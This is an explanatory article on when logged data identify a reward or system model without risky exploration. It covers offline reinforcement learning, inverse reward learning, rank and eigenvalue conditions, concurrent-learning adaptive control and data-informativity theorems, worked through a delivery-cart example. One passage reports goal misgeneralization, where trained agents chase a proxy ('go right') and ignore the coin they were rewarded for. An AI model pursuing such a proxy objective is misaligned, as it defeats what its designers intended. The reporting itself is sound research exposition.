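# When Logged Behavior Is Enough to Identify an Objective Without Risky Exploration

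## What can a log of past behavior reveal about an objective?

Reinforcement learning and control engineering both study an agent that makes a series of decisions and tries to collect a high total score. The reward function gives the immediate score of each action; control engineers usually work with its negative, the cost. Textbook problems supply this function, but in practice it may be unknown. Even when it is known, the long-run value of a new way of acting may not be. The only evidence may be a log, a fixed set of past records that the learner cannot add to. An objective is identifiable when the distribution of such data, together with the stated assumptions, rules out all but one candidate. Logs often leave many candidates, either because the records are too alike or because the problem itself creates an ambiguity that more records would not resolve.

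### States, actions and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. The behavior policy is the one that produced the actions in the log.

In a simple example, a delivery cart has a battery that is either full or low. With a full battery, the cart can drive slowly or fast. Driving slowly earns a reward of 1, and roadside charging keeps the battery full. Driving fast earns 1.8 but leaves the battery low. With a low battery, the cart can only recharge, which earns 0 and makes the battery full again.

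A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its size. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there onward, and the Bellman equation ties each value to the next:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and E averages over the possible next states. With γ = 0.9, a cart that always drives slowly has V = 1 + 0.9V, so its value is 10. A cart that alternates fast trips with recharging has V = 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, or about 9.5. Slow driving therefore has the higher value, even though a fast trip gives a larger immediate reward. With γ = 0.5 the two values are 2 and 2.4, and the order reverses, so an observer who sees only slow driving learns little about the reward without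 knowing the driver's discount factor γ. A log of slow trips also doesn't show the reward for fast driving or its effect on the battery, and the Bellman equation requires both to value fast driving.

### Why the learner may not be free to experiment

One fast trip would fill the gap. That trip would be exploration, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes as taking actions that do not seem ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. It would leave the cart with a flat battery. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) reports a more damaging case from work on autonomous helicopters. The first crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the limits of flight by hand, moved the sticks through their extreme ranges and overstrained the rotor head, which disintegrated in mid-air. Abbeel and Ng proved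 that a learner who starts from a teacher's demonstration can come close to the teacher's performance without deliberate exploration, by repeatedly flying the policy that currently looks best and adding each failure to the data. This procedure still requires new flights, so it cannot be used with only a fixed log.

In medicine, exploration raises ethical as well as practical objections. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) points out that letting an algorithm try potentially harmful insulin or sepsis treatments would expose patients to risks that are unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Researchers therefore turn to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the log alone. Of 50 such healthcare studies the paper reviews, three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and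 the other 45 relied on historical data.

Driving logs are plentiful but cover a narrow range of behavior. Each recorded scene contains only one future, even where several actions would have been valid, and dangerous deviations and recoveries are rare, according to *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi. Its engineers trained a policy by letting it explore simulated worlds built from the logs, up to 196,608 of them in parallel, and the policy outscored a replay of the human driving on the nuPlan benchmark. This approach requires a usable simulator and a reward that somebody has already specified. Jiang and Xie (2025) observe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that accurate simulators are hard to build when patients, students or customers are part of the environment. In those cases, the real environment is the only one available.

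### Three kinds of log

The most direct kind of log contains a measured outcome or reward at every step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formulation, in which a behavior policy, possibly unknown, collects a dataset of states, actions, next states and rewards once. The learner can see the reward of a recorded action, up to noise, but remains uncertain about rewards outside the recorded data and the value of policies that would act differently. Data processing can spoil even this kind of log. Frost and colleagues found that sorting intensive-care records into fixed time intervals reversed the apparent order of cause and effect for over 70% of paired glucose readings and insulin adjustments within the same interval.

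A log of expert actions has no reward column. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives physicians' treatment decisions and the maneuvers of expert pilots and drivers as examples. Inferring the reward behind such choices, called inverse reinforcement learning, requires an assumption about how the expert chooses. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) lists several: the expert may be optimal, optimal to within a margin, or random in a way that favors better actions. Each assumption makes the same log compatible with a different set of rewards. Kang notes that the choices show which actions look better in a given state, but not how much of the difference comes from immediate reward and how much from later value. For example, an observer cannot tell whether the cart is slow because fast trips earn too little reward or because recharging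 is penalized too heavily.

In a comparison log, a person looks at two stretches of behavior and picks the better one. A common model, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) sets out, gives the probability of picking the first as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where G₁ and G₂ are the discounted reward totals, or returns, and β expresses how consistently the person chooses. If β = 1, a stretch whose return is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and a learner who observes 73% can work back to a difference of 1. Unlimited comparisons of this sort, with everything relevant in view, fix all returns up to a common constant. That is enough to determine the best policy, although more than one reward function may fit.

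### Two features that always move together

Suppose now that the cart's reward depends on speed and energy use through two unknown weights:

r = w₁ × speed + w₂ × energy

This is a linear parametrization, and the pair (speed, energy) is its regressor, the known vector that multiplies the unknown weights. One candidate objective has weights (3, −1), so it rewards speed and penalizes energy use. The other has weights (1, 0), so it depends only on speed. In the first three records below, energy use is twice speed.

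| Speed | Energy | Score with weights (3, −1) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The two candidates give identical scores on those three records, and more records with the same ratio of energy to speed would not distinguish them. Their weight vectors differ by (2, −1), so their scores differ by 2 × speed − energy, which is zero on every such record. Any weights of the form (1 + 2t, −t) fit equally well.

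We can detect this from the Gram matrix without guessing the rival objective. The Gram matrix is the sum, over all records, of each regressor multiplied by its own transpose. For the first three records, its rows are (14, 28) and (28, 56). Its rank, the number of independent directions that the regressors span, is 1, which is one less than the number of weights. Its null space, the set of directions in which the weights can move without changing any recorded score, is the line through the origin and (2, −1). Its smallest eigenvalue is the smallest possible sum of squared changes in the recorded scores when the weights move by one unit, which here is 0. The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is therefore infinite.

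The fourth record is slow and uses a lot of energy, as when the cart hauls a heavy load uphill. Its measured score of −1 rules out the weights (1, 0) and, together with the earlier records, leaves (3, −1) as the only solution. The Gram matrix now has rows (15, 32) and (32, 72) and rank 2. Its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.65 and its condition number is about 133. Adaptive control has an ongoing version of this full-rank requirement, called persistent excitation, in which the regressors must keep spanning every direction.

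Without measured scores, the climb reveals less about the weights. Someone would have to compare it with an alternative, such as standing still at zero speed and zero energy. Standing still scores higher under the weights (3, −1) and the climb scores higher under (1, 0), so a reliable preference would rule out one of these candidates but leave a range of other weights possible.

The same confusion arises in trained agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game in which the only reward came from a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Throughout training, "get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same score. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure,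 and more randomization helped further. One accurate record is enough in the algebra above, but a neural network trained on mostly ambiguous cases may need many, because its training is not guaranteed to settle on the objective that fits the exceptions.

Testing a reward model on held-out records of the same kind gives little protection against misidentifying the objective. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found on three benchmark tasks that reward models trained on many comparisons predicted new comparisons accurately, but agents that optimized these models learned poor policies.

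### What the learner wants to know

How much the missing direction matters depends on the aim. An engineer who wants to recover the parameters, perhaps to transfer them to another vehicle, needs a null space that contains only zero. Predicting the value of a given policy can be easier. If a policy keeps energy use at twice speed, its value is the same under (3, −1) and (1, 0), so the first three records are enough to predict that value correctly even though they do not identify the weights.

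To choose a good policy, the learner only needs to rank the options correctly, but the options may include behavior unlike anything in the log. Offline reinforcement learning measures this mismatch with concentrability, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains it. If the cart must pick a speed between 1 and 3 on a flat road, 3 is best under both objectives, but the objectives disagree about whether it should climb the hill or stand still.

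*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test of whether a data source is sufficient. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be the answer the learner wants, such as an optimal policy. The source is sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions, f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The most demanding choice of g is the reward function itself. For other choices, some ambiguity about the reward may be harmless. Because g depends on the intended use, the test has to be repeated whenever that use changes.

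### Poor data and structural ambiguity

If the three flat-road records come from one week, and the same driver climbs hills in other weeks, the ambiguity comes from limited data and a longer log would remove it. But if the cart's gearing makes energy use equal to twice the speed on every road, no log from this cart can separate the two objectives. Ambiguity is structural when no amount of data from the given expert and environment can distinguish between the objectives. It is harmless while the weights are used only for this cart, but becomes a problem when someone applies them to a cart with different gears. If a driver never climbs hills, the ambiguity is also structural relative to that driver, though data from a second driver could resolve it.

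Different objectives can also produce the same expert behavior. Weights of (6, −2) rank all behavior exactly as (3, −1) do, so an expert who always takes the best action acts identically under both. Kang shows that even when the expert's randomness reveals the scale of the reward, the reward can be recovered only up to a term that depends on the state, however rich the data.

Systems biology, where researchers fit differential equations to a few measurable quantities, has well-developed terms for this distinction. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) call a parameter structurally identifiable if equal model outputs imply equal values of that parameter, and practically identifiable if the available data yield a finite confidence interval for it. More measurements of the same quantities can fix a practical failure. According to *Observability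 and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), new data can fix a structural failure only if they change what the experimenter measures. For rewards, the equivalent would be adding comparisons to a log of expert actions or watching the expert do a different task. Fitting software returns a set of weights whether or not the data identify them, so getting an answer does not show that it is the only one. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists the belief that such an answer is unique as a common mistake.

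### Exact identification and noisy estimates

An objective can be identifiable in principle and still be badly estimated. For a linear system with directly measured states, *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) writes the least-squares error as a sum of noise-times-regressor terms multiplied by the inverse of the Gram matrix. Inverting the matrix turns a small eigenvalue into a large one, which amplifies noise in a weakly recorded direction. The same formula applies to the cart. Suppose each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the uphill record (1, 4), the standard error in the least informed direction is about 0.12. If that record were (1, 2.1) instead, the rank would still be 2, so exact scores would still identify the weights. But the smallest eigenvalue would fall to about 0.0019 and the standard error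 would rise to 2.3, slightly more than the distance between (3, −1) and (1, 0). Collecting every record a hundred times would cut the standard error to 0.23.

Researchers disagree about how well this eigenvalue test works outside linear models. The general counterpart of the Gram matrix is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) proves that, under its own definition, all parameters are practically identifiable exactly when this matrix is invertible, and it uses the eigenvectors to find the parameter directions that the data don't constrain. Wieland and colleagues accept the matrix's confidence intervals for linear regression but consider it misleading for nonlinear models. They show a case in which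 it gives a finite interval even though the data place no lower bound on the parameter. The eigenvalues are therefore a sound guide for a linear reward with measured scores, but for a neural network they apply only near the current estimate.

The number of records required also depends on the method. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, in which the behavior policy picks an action at random at each step. A standard way to evaluate a policy that always takes the same action is to reweight each recorded sequence by how much more likely it would be under that policy. This gives the exact answer with unlimited data, but only one sequence in 2^H matches the policy over H steps, which for 20 steps is fewer than one in a million. A method that pools the records by state and action needs far fewer records, because every step starts from the same state and about half of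 the steps take the action in question.

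## When can stored data replace continued excitation in adaptive control?

Control engineers face uninformative records in machines that must keep running while they learn. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) defines the goal of adaptive control as the real-time control of uncertain dynamic systems. A typical case is an aircraft whose controller must correct its estimates of unknown aerodynamic coefficients in flight. These unknowns describe the dynamics rather than a reward, but they usually multiply a known regressor, as w₁ and w₂ do in the cart's reward. The conditions under which data determine them therefore also apply to a linear reward with measured scores.

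### One direction at a time

The simplest online estimator uses only the current measurement. It compares the measured output y with the prediction φᵀŵ, where φ is the current regressor and ŵ the current estimate of the weights, and corrects the estimate in proportion to the error:

dŵ/dt = φ (y − φᵀŵ)

The bracket is a single number, so the estimate can only move along φ. On the cart's flat road, every regressor is a multiple of (1, 2). An estimate that starts at (0, 0) moves along that line to (0.2, 0.4) and stops there because it predicts every flat-road score exactly. The true weights are (3, −1), so the estimate has the wrong sign for the energy weight. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (Patil, 2026) describes the same limit geometrically, with the squared error of one observation curved in at most one parameter direction and flat in the others.

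The estimate could move along (1, 4) only during a hill climb. After a short climb, the estimator goes back to matching flat-road scores, and any remaining error in the direction (2, −1) stays.

Most adaptive controllers correct their estimates with the tracking error, which is the gap between where the system is and where it should be. Take a system with one state x, control input u and unknown weights w:

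ẋ = φᵀw + u

The controller cancels its own estimate of the unknown term and steers x toward a desired path x_d. With tracking error e = x − x_d and a feedback gain c > 0, it applies

u = ẋ_d − φᵀŵ − ce

Substitution gives ė = φᵀz − ce, where z = w − ŵ is the parameter error. The standard update, dŵ/dt = φe, again moves the estimate only along φ. When the weights form a matrix, the update has rank at most one (Chowdhary and Johnson, 2011, *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning*).

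An adaptive controller can track well even when its parameter estimates are poor. If φᵀz = 0 along the whole path, the parameter error causes no tracking error, so nothing corrects it. Chowdhary (2010) observes in his doctoral thesis, *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation*, that ordinary adaptive controllers often improve little even when the system repeats a command.

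### What persistent excitation demands

The classical remedy is persistent excitation, which requires constants T > 0 and α > 0 such that

∫ φ(τ) φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ⪰ αI, integrating from t to t + T, for every t ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequality means that for every unit vector v, the integral of (φᵀv)² over the window is at least α. Equivalently, the smallest eigenvalue of each window's Gram matrix must be at least α. The flat road fails for any α, because the integral is zero along the direction (2, −1) in every window. Patil shows that, with Gaussian noise, the Gram matrix equals the Fisher information matrix up to scaling by the noise variance. Persistent excitation therefore requires a minimum amount of information about every direction in every window.

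Persistent excitation is hard to maintain because the condition must hold for every t. Once a controller brings the system to its target and holds it there, the regressor stops changing. According to Chowdhary and Johnson, constant and exponentially decaying reference signals are not persistently exciting, and an exciting signal needs as many spectral lines, or distinct frequencies, as there are unknown weights. Engineers usually meet the condition by adding a probing signal, but Parikh, Kamalapurkar and Dixon (2015) note in *Integral Concurrent Learning* that the usual stability analysis leaves this signal out. Probing an aircraft this way uses energy and pulls it off its intended path for as long as learning continues. Engineers also cannot confirm during operation that a signal is persistently exciting, because that depends on its future values.

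### Concurrent learning

In *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation* (2010), a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, Chowdhary and Johnson proposed to reuse old measurements. Their controller keeps selected records in a history stack and applies them at every update together with the current measurement. In the notation above, the update becomes

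dŵ/dt = φe + k Σⱼ φⱼ (yⱼ − φⱼᵀŵ)

where k > 0 is a gain, φⱼ is the regressor of record j, and yⱼ = ẋⱼ − uⱼ is the contribution of the unknown term φⱼᵀw when the controller made the record. The estimator recomputes each bracket with its latest ŵ, so an old record keeps correcting the estimate until the estimate fits it. A single stored climb would go on pulling the cart's estimate along (1, 4) long after the cart had returned to the flat.

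The rank condition requires the stored regressors to span all m parameter directions:

rank [φ₁, …, φ_p] = m

This is equivalent to requiring the stored Gram matrix M = Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ to have a positive smallest eigenvalue. The controller can check this condition at any moment because it depends only on a finite list of past records. If it holds, the tracking error and the parameter error both converge to zero exponentially, provided that the unknown term is a linear combination of known functions.

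We can derive this in a few lines if the records are exact and w is constant. Then yⱼ = φⱼᵀw, the stored term equals kMz, and the parameter error obeys dz/dt = −φe − kMz. The proof tracks a Lyapunov function, a measure of total error that is zero only when both errors are zero:

V = ½e² + ½zᵀz

Differentiating V and inserting the two error equations gives

dV/dt = e(φᵀz − ce) + zᵀ(−φe − kMz) = −ce² − k zᵀMz

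The two terms that contain φ cancel. Without a history stack only −ce² remains, so V can stop falling while z is still large. With a full-rank stack, zᵀMz is at least λ|z|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of M. Hence

dV/dt ≤ −ce² − kλ|z|² ≤ −2rV, where r is the smaller of c and kλ

It follows that V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−2rt), so the combined size of the two errors shrinks at least as fast as e^(−rt). If the feedback gain c does not limit the guaranteed rate, λ determines it. The bound does not depend on the current regressor, so it holds even if the system never moves again.

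Parikh and colleagues also analyze the period before the stack reaches full rank. V cannot grow during this period, so the errors stay bounded, and they converge exponentially once the stack is complete. The controller may still replace records later, as long as λ stays above some positive lower bound, because M does not appear in V.

### Full rank can still mean slow learning

Suppose one controller has stored the regressors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its Gram matrix is the identity, whose smallest eigenvalue is 1. Another controller has stored (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so its Gram matrix has rows (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.01), and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.00499. Both stacks have full rank and pass the test.

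If k = 1 and the system is at rest with φ = 0, the first controller reduces every parameter error to 1% of its initial size in 4.6 seconds. The second needs about 920 seconds in its worst direction, or 200 times as long. That direction is almost exactly the second weight, which is hard to distinguish from the first using the two stored regressors. In the equations above, raising k to 200 would restore the speed. But a digital controller updates in steps, and the higher gain also multiplies the largest eigenvalue, about 2.005, so steps large enough to correct the second weight quickly can overshoot in the direction of that eigenvalue.

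It therefore pays to choose records for their effect on the smallest eigenvalue. The algorithm of Chowdhary and Johnson first fills the stack with points that differ enough from the last one stored. Once the stack is full, it tries the new point in place of each old one, computes the smallest singular value of the resulting stack, and accepts the best replacement only if that value rises. (The singular values of the matrix of stored regressors are the square roots of the eigenvalues of M.)

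They compared this rule with two simpler ones in a 40-second simulation of wing rock, a rolling oscillation of agile aircraft. The controller had six weights to learn. Without a history stack, the weights stopped changing when the aircraft settled, before they had reached their true values.

| History stack | Rule once the stack is full | Final smallest singular value | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
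| Static | Keep the first records | 0.0265 | Approached the true values but ended well short |
| Cyclic | Newest record replaces oldest | 0.0980 | Ended closer |
| Singular-value selection | Replace only if the smallest singular value rises | 0.3519 | Converged within 20 seconds |

In the paper's text, these figures describe the Gram matrix, but the plot labels them as singular values of the stored regressors. If the plot is right, the Gram matrix's eigenvalues are the squares of these figures, and the guaranteed rate of the best stack is about 176 times that of the static one rather than 13 times.

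Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Learning Adaptive Control without Excitation Condition*, point out that a threshold for deciding what to record may exclude a weak signal that carries information about a new direction. They instead accumulate all the data continuously and discount only directions that already have plenty of data.

### Avoiding the state derivative

Each stored target yⱼ = ẋⱼ − uⱼ contains a rate of change, which sensors seldom measure directly. Computing it from successive readings amplifies noise severely. In a simulation by Parikh and colleagues, readings came every 0.0004 seconds and had noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a raw central difference would have a noise standard deviation of about 530. Filtering helps, and because the data are already recorded, a smoother can use readings from before and after each point. But smoothers and filters need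 tuning, and their remaining error is hard to bound in advance.

Integral concurrent learning removes the derivative by integrating the system equation over a short window of length Δ:

x(t) − x(t − Δ) − ∫ u dτ = (∫ φ dτ)ᵀ w

The left-hand side can be computed from recorded states and inputs. It replaces yⱼ, the integrated regressor replaces φⱼ, and the convergence proof still holds. The rank condition now applies to the integrated regressors, so whether it is met can depend on the window length. If a regressor's positive and negative values cancel over the window, its integral is zero and adds no information to the stack.

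Parikh and colleagues compared the derivative-based and integral methods in 200 simulated trials with random gains, 20 stored records and four unknown parameters whose true values were 5, 10, 15 and 20. They optimized the filter window for the derivative-based method beforehand. The derivative-based method's average steady-state errors in the four parameters were 0.18, 1.34, 0.38 and 0.24, and the integral method's were 0.05, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.11.

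### Evidence from flight

In *Flight Test Validation of a Neural Network based Long Term Learning Adaptive Flight Controller*, Chowdhary and Johnson tested an early version of concurrent learning on the GTMax, an unmanned helicopter based on the Yamaha RMAX. The helicopter repeated three kinds of maneuver with and without the stored data: forward steps, ovals at 50 feet per second, and abrupt reversals in which it climbed, fell back and turned around. The first two ovals used a commanded acceleration of 30 feet per second squared, which pushed the control of main-rotor lift to its limit, and the rest used 20.

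Stored data reduced the tracking error clearly in the ovals and modestly in the forward steps, where the baseline controller was already well tuned. In the reversals, the error peaks were smaller, but a second pass was only marginally better than the first. Some network weights settled toward constant values during the forward steps. They oscillated less than before during the ovals but did not fully converge, and they showed no clear convergence during the reversals.

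These flights do not test the exponential theorem. The controller used a neural network with a hidden layer, so its output was not linear in all its weights. It also projected the correction from stored data onto directions orthogonal to the current correction, so that old records could not slow its response to new ones. Chowdhary and Johnson's journal article on the method, *Theory and flight-Test validation of a concurrent-learning adaptive controller* (2011), proves only that all signals stay bounded for this version.

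A later experiment at MIT used a model that was linear in its weights. In *Rapid Transfer Of Controllers Between UAVs Using Learning-Based Adaptive Control*, Chowdhary, Wu and colleagues transferred the control gains of a 316-gram quadrotor to a 96-gram one and used adaptation to compensate for the differences. The smaller quadrotor flew five sets of three figure-eights. With the transferred gains alone, it missed the extremes of the commanded path by more than 30 centimeters. With a history stack of 51 records, its horizontal errors fell from set to set and ended well below those of an ordinary adaptive controller.

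The team then flew four random trajectories and repeated all four. Concurrent learning had the lowest error of the methods in that test, which included a conventional controller with a hand-tuned integral gain. The ordinary adaptive controller did not improve with repetition. Only the figure-eight flights included a variant of concurrent learning that chose its own basis functions, and it did worst in the vertical direction. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that the constant commanded height in those flights may have led it to choose functions too close together, though they also mention unmodeled delays.

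The quadrotor results are good evidence that stored data help a controller predict and cancel its errors on paths like those it has flown. They are weaker evidence that the controller found the right parameters, because nobody knows the true weights of a real quadrotor's error model.

### Noise and outdated records

Reusing the data in a history stack also reuses its errors, and these errors are amplified in directions that the data barely covers, as in ordinary least squares. With the stored regressors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), an error of 0.1 in one target shifts the second weight by 1. A higher gain only makes the estimate reach the wrong value sooner.

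In *Concurrent Learning for Parameter Estimation Using Dynamic State-Derivative Estimators*, Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues (2017) report that the remaining parameter error is of the same order as the worst derivative error in the stack of stored data. The derivative estimates are poorest just after the start, so the first records can cause lasting error in the parameter estimates. Their algorithm therefore collects newer records in a second stack, which replaces the working stack once it is rich enough and enough time has passed since the last replacement.

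The working stack in this method starts with arbitrary full-rank contents, which keep the estimate bounded until real data arrive. If rank were the only test, these contents would pass, even though they contain no information about the system. Patil makes the general point that a regularizer, such as a penalty on large weights, can give an estimation problem a unique solution without making the observations more informative.

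Accurate records can also go out of date. Suppose the cart's energy weight changes from −1 to −2 after it has stored the climb with regressor (1, 4). The stored score is still −1, but a new climb would score −5, and the stack keeps pulling the estimate toward the old weights. *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (Ogri, Satharasi and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem, known as loss of alertness, and shows why simply discounting old data may not solve it. In the paper's example, the regressor is rich for one second and then stays at (1, 1). If the estimator goes on discounting all directions equally, its information about (1, −1) fades and nothing replaces it. It could stop discounting to preserve that information, but then the information matrix would grow without limit along (1, 1).

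Directional forgetting discounts old data only along directions in which new data are arriving. In the method of Ogri and colleagues, this keeps the information matrix bounded after a single period of excitation, provided the model is exactly linear in known functions. But directional forgetting also keeps old information about the direction (1, −1), even if it is no longer true. If the parameters have changed along a direction that the system no longer visits, detecting the change requires new data along that direction.

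### The excitation must still have happened once

Concurrent learning removes the need for continuing excitation, but the system must still be excited long enough to record an informative stack of data. This weaker requirement is called finite excitation, which means the integral inequality has to hold over one interval instead of every window. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) states that its rank condition implies finite excitation but not persistent excitation. If producing the first informative records is dangerous, concurrent learning limits how long the danger lasts but does not remove it.

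Sometimes the intended task supplies the excitation. For Euler–Lagrange systems, a class that includes robot arms, *Concurrent Learning Based Adaptive Control of Euler Lagrange Systems with Guaranteed Parameter Convergence* (Zergeroglu, Tatlicioglu and Obuz, 2022) builds the stack beforehand from the desired trajectory. The system then needs no separate initial phase of excitation, but the desired trajectory must be varied enough. Chowdhary and Johnson note that a pre-recorded stack that satisfies the rank condition gives the exponential guarantee from the start, so records from an earlier test program that already took the risk would also work, if the system has not changed since.

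Without any such source, a controller may still perform well. Shen and colleagues split the parameter error into two components, one in directions the system has excited and one in directions it has not. Their controller drives the state and the excited component to zero without any excitation condition, while the unexcited component keeps its initial value. This is enough for control because an error in a direction the regressor has never entered has not affected the motion. Similarly, the cart's estimate of (0.2, 0.4) does no harm until the first climb with regressor (1, 4), for which it gives a predicted score of 1.8 instead of −1.

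## Must the data identify the whole system before they can guide control?

For linear systems, control theorists have worked out exactly when a task can tolerate parameters that the data leave undetermined. The system is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

where x lists n state variables, u lists m control inputs, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The cost function is known here (recovering an unknown cost from a controller's behavior is a separate problem). But A and B determine where each action leads, so the value of a policy depends on them.

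### One controller for every consistent system

*Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) starts from the set of all pairs (A, B) that could have produced the log. Data are informative for a property, such as controllability, if every system in this set has it. For a control task, a single controller must also succeed on every system in the set, because we cannot tell from the log which system is the real one.

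Suppose first that the records are exact. Let the columns of X₋ be the recorded states, those of U₋ the inputs applied in them, and those of X₊ the states that followed. Every consistent system satisfies X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋, and this equation has a unique solution exactly when

rank [X₋ ; U₋] = n + m

where the semicolon means that X₋ sits on top of U₋. This is the rank condition on a history stack again, with the state and input together as the regressor. It takes at least n + m records to satisfy it.

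Let x be a cart's distance from a target position and u a correction, with x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), where a and b are unknown. In the log's only record, the cart applied u = −0.5 at x = 1 and the next state was 0.3, so a − 0.5b = 0.3. The pairs (a, b) = (0.8, 1) and (1.3, 2) both fit, as does any other pair with a = 0.3 + 0.5b. The matrix of logged states and inputs has rank 1, and identifying a and b would require rank 2.

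If the controller always applies u = −0.5x, the next state is (a − 0.5b)x, which equals 0.3x for every system consistent with the data. The distance shrinks by 70% at each step, even if the true a is 1.3 and the cart would drift away without control. If the controller instead applies u = Kx with any other gain K, the next state is (0.3 + b(K + 0.5))x, and some consistent value of b makes the system unstable.

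The general theorem of van Waarde and colleagues has the same structure. Data are informative for stabilization by state feedback if and only if X₋ has rank n and some right inverse X₋† (a matrix with X₋X₋† = I) makes X₊X₋† stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. The controller u = Kx then has K = U₋X₋†, and A + BK = X₊X₋† for every system consistent with the data. The log therefore determines how the system behaves under this controller, even if it doesn't determine A and B individually, and n records can be enough. In one of the paper's examples, two records of an unstable system with two states and one input yield a stabilizing gain, although identification would take three.

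What the records contain matters as well as how many there are. Suppose the cart's only record had been x = 0, u = 1 and a next state of 1. This record identifies b = 1 but contains no information about a. If a = 1, a stabilizing gain must lie between −2 and 0; if a = −1, it must lie between 0 and 2. No single gain works for both systems, so this record is not enough to choose a safe controller, whereas the first log was enough even though it identified neither parameter.

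The first log contained evidence about the states and actions that its controller would produce. In general, every pair (x, Kx) must lie in the span of the recorded state-input pairs. Single-policy concentrability in offline reinforcement learning similarly requires a log to cover one target policy. With more records than states, the controller can combine recorded actions into behavior that nobody has tried.

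The guarantee can still hold when the data contain small errors. If a disturbance of at most 0.1 affected the recorded next state, a − 0.5b lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the gain −0.5 still stabilizes every system consistent with the data. If the disturbance could have been as large as 0.8, a − 0.5b could be 1.1, and the guarantee fails. A later survey, *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023), extends the framework to noisy data with a known bound on the noise.

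### Optimal control asks for more

The linear-quadratic problem is to bring the state to zero at the lowest total cost

J = Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

where Q is positive semidefinite, so no state has a negative cost, and R is positive definite, so every nonzero input costs something. With Q = R = 1, the cart's single record leaves the best gain undetermined:

| Consistent system (a, b) | Optimal gain | Lowest cost from x = 1 | Cost of gain −0.5 |
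|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.6) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.374 |
| (0.8, 1) | −0.462 | 1.370 | 1.374 |
| (1.3, 2) | −0.549 | 1.357 | 1.374 |

Van Waarde and colleagues prove that this happens with almost any log that fails to identify the system. Data are informative for linear-quadratic control if and only if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. The data identify (A, B) uniquely, and the linear-quadratic problem has a solution for that system.
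2. Every consistent system has the same A, this A is stable, and QA = 0. The optimal gain is then K = 0.

The second condition covers the special case in which the best input is always zero. With no input, every state after the first has the form Ax, and QA = 0 means that such states add nothing to the objective. Because A is stable, the state also goes to zero. No input can improve on this, so the unknown B is irrelevant. For example, if the only record for a cart is x = 1, u = 0 and a next state of 0, then a is 0 and b could be anything, but the best correction is always zero.

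The cart also shows why identification is otherwise unavoidable. Suppose the gain −0.5 were optimal. From x = 1, the controller would choose u to minimize u² + P(a + bu)², where P = 1.374 is the cost of continuing from a state of size 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Pb × (next state), or 0.5 = 1.374 × b × 0.3. The only solution is b ≈ 1.213, which makes a ≈ 0.907. The learner would therefore have to know both parameters to know that −0.5 is optimal. A stabilizing controller need only produce an acceptable next state, but an optimal one must balance the cost of a slightly larger correction against its benefit, which depends on b.

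The theorem concerns exact optimality, and a policy that falls short of it may lose only a modest amount. The gain −0.5 has a cost of 1.374 from x = 1 in every system consistent with the log, so the log determines this policy's cost, though not which policy is best. Every policy has a cost of at least 1, because the starting state alone contributes that much. The learner can therefore guarantee a cost at most about 37% above the optimum without knowing a or b.

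### A controller that confirms its own mistake

Van Waarde and colleagues note in their survey that the theorem agrees with an older result about adaptive controllers, which generate their own data. In *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control*, Polderman (1986) studied controllers that estimate the system and then act as if the estimate were correct, a strategy called certainty equivalence.

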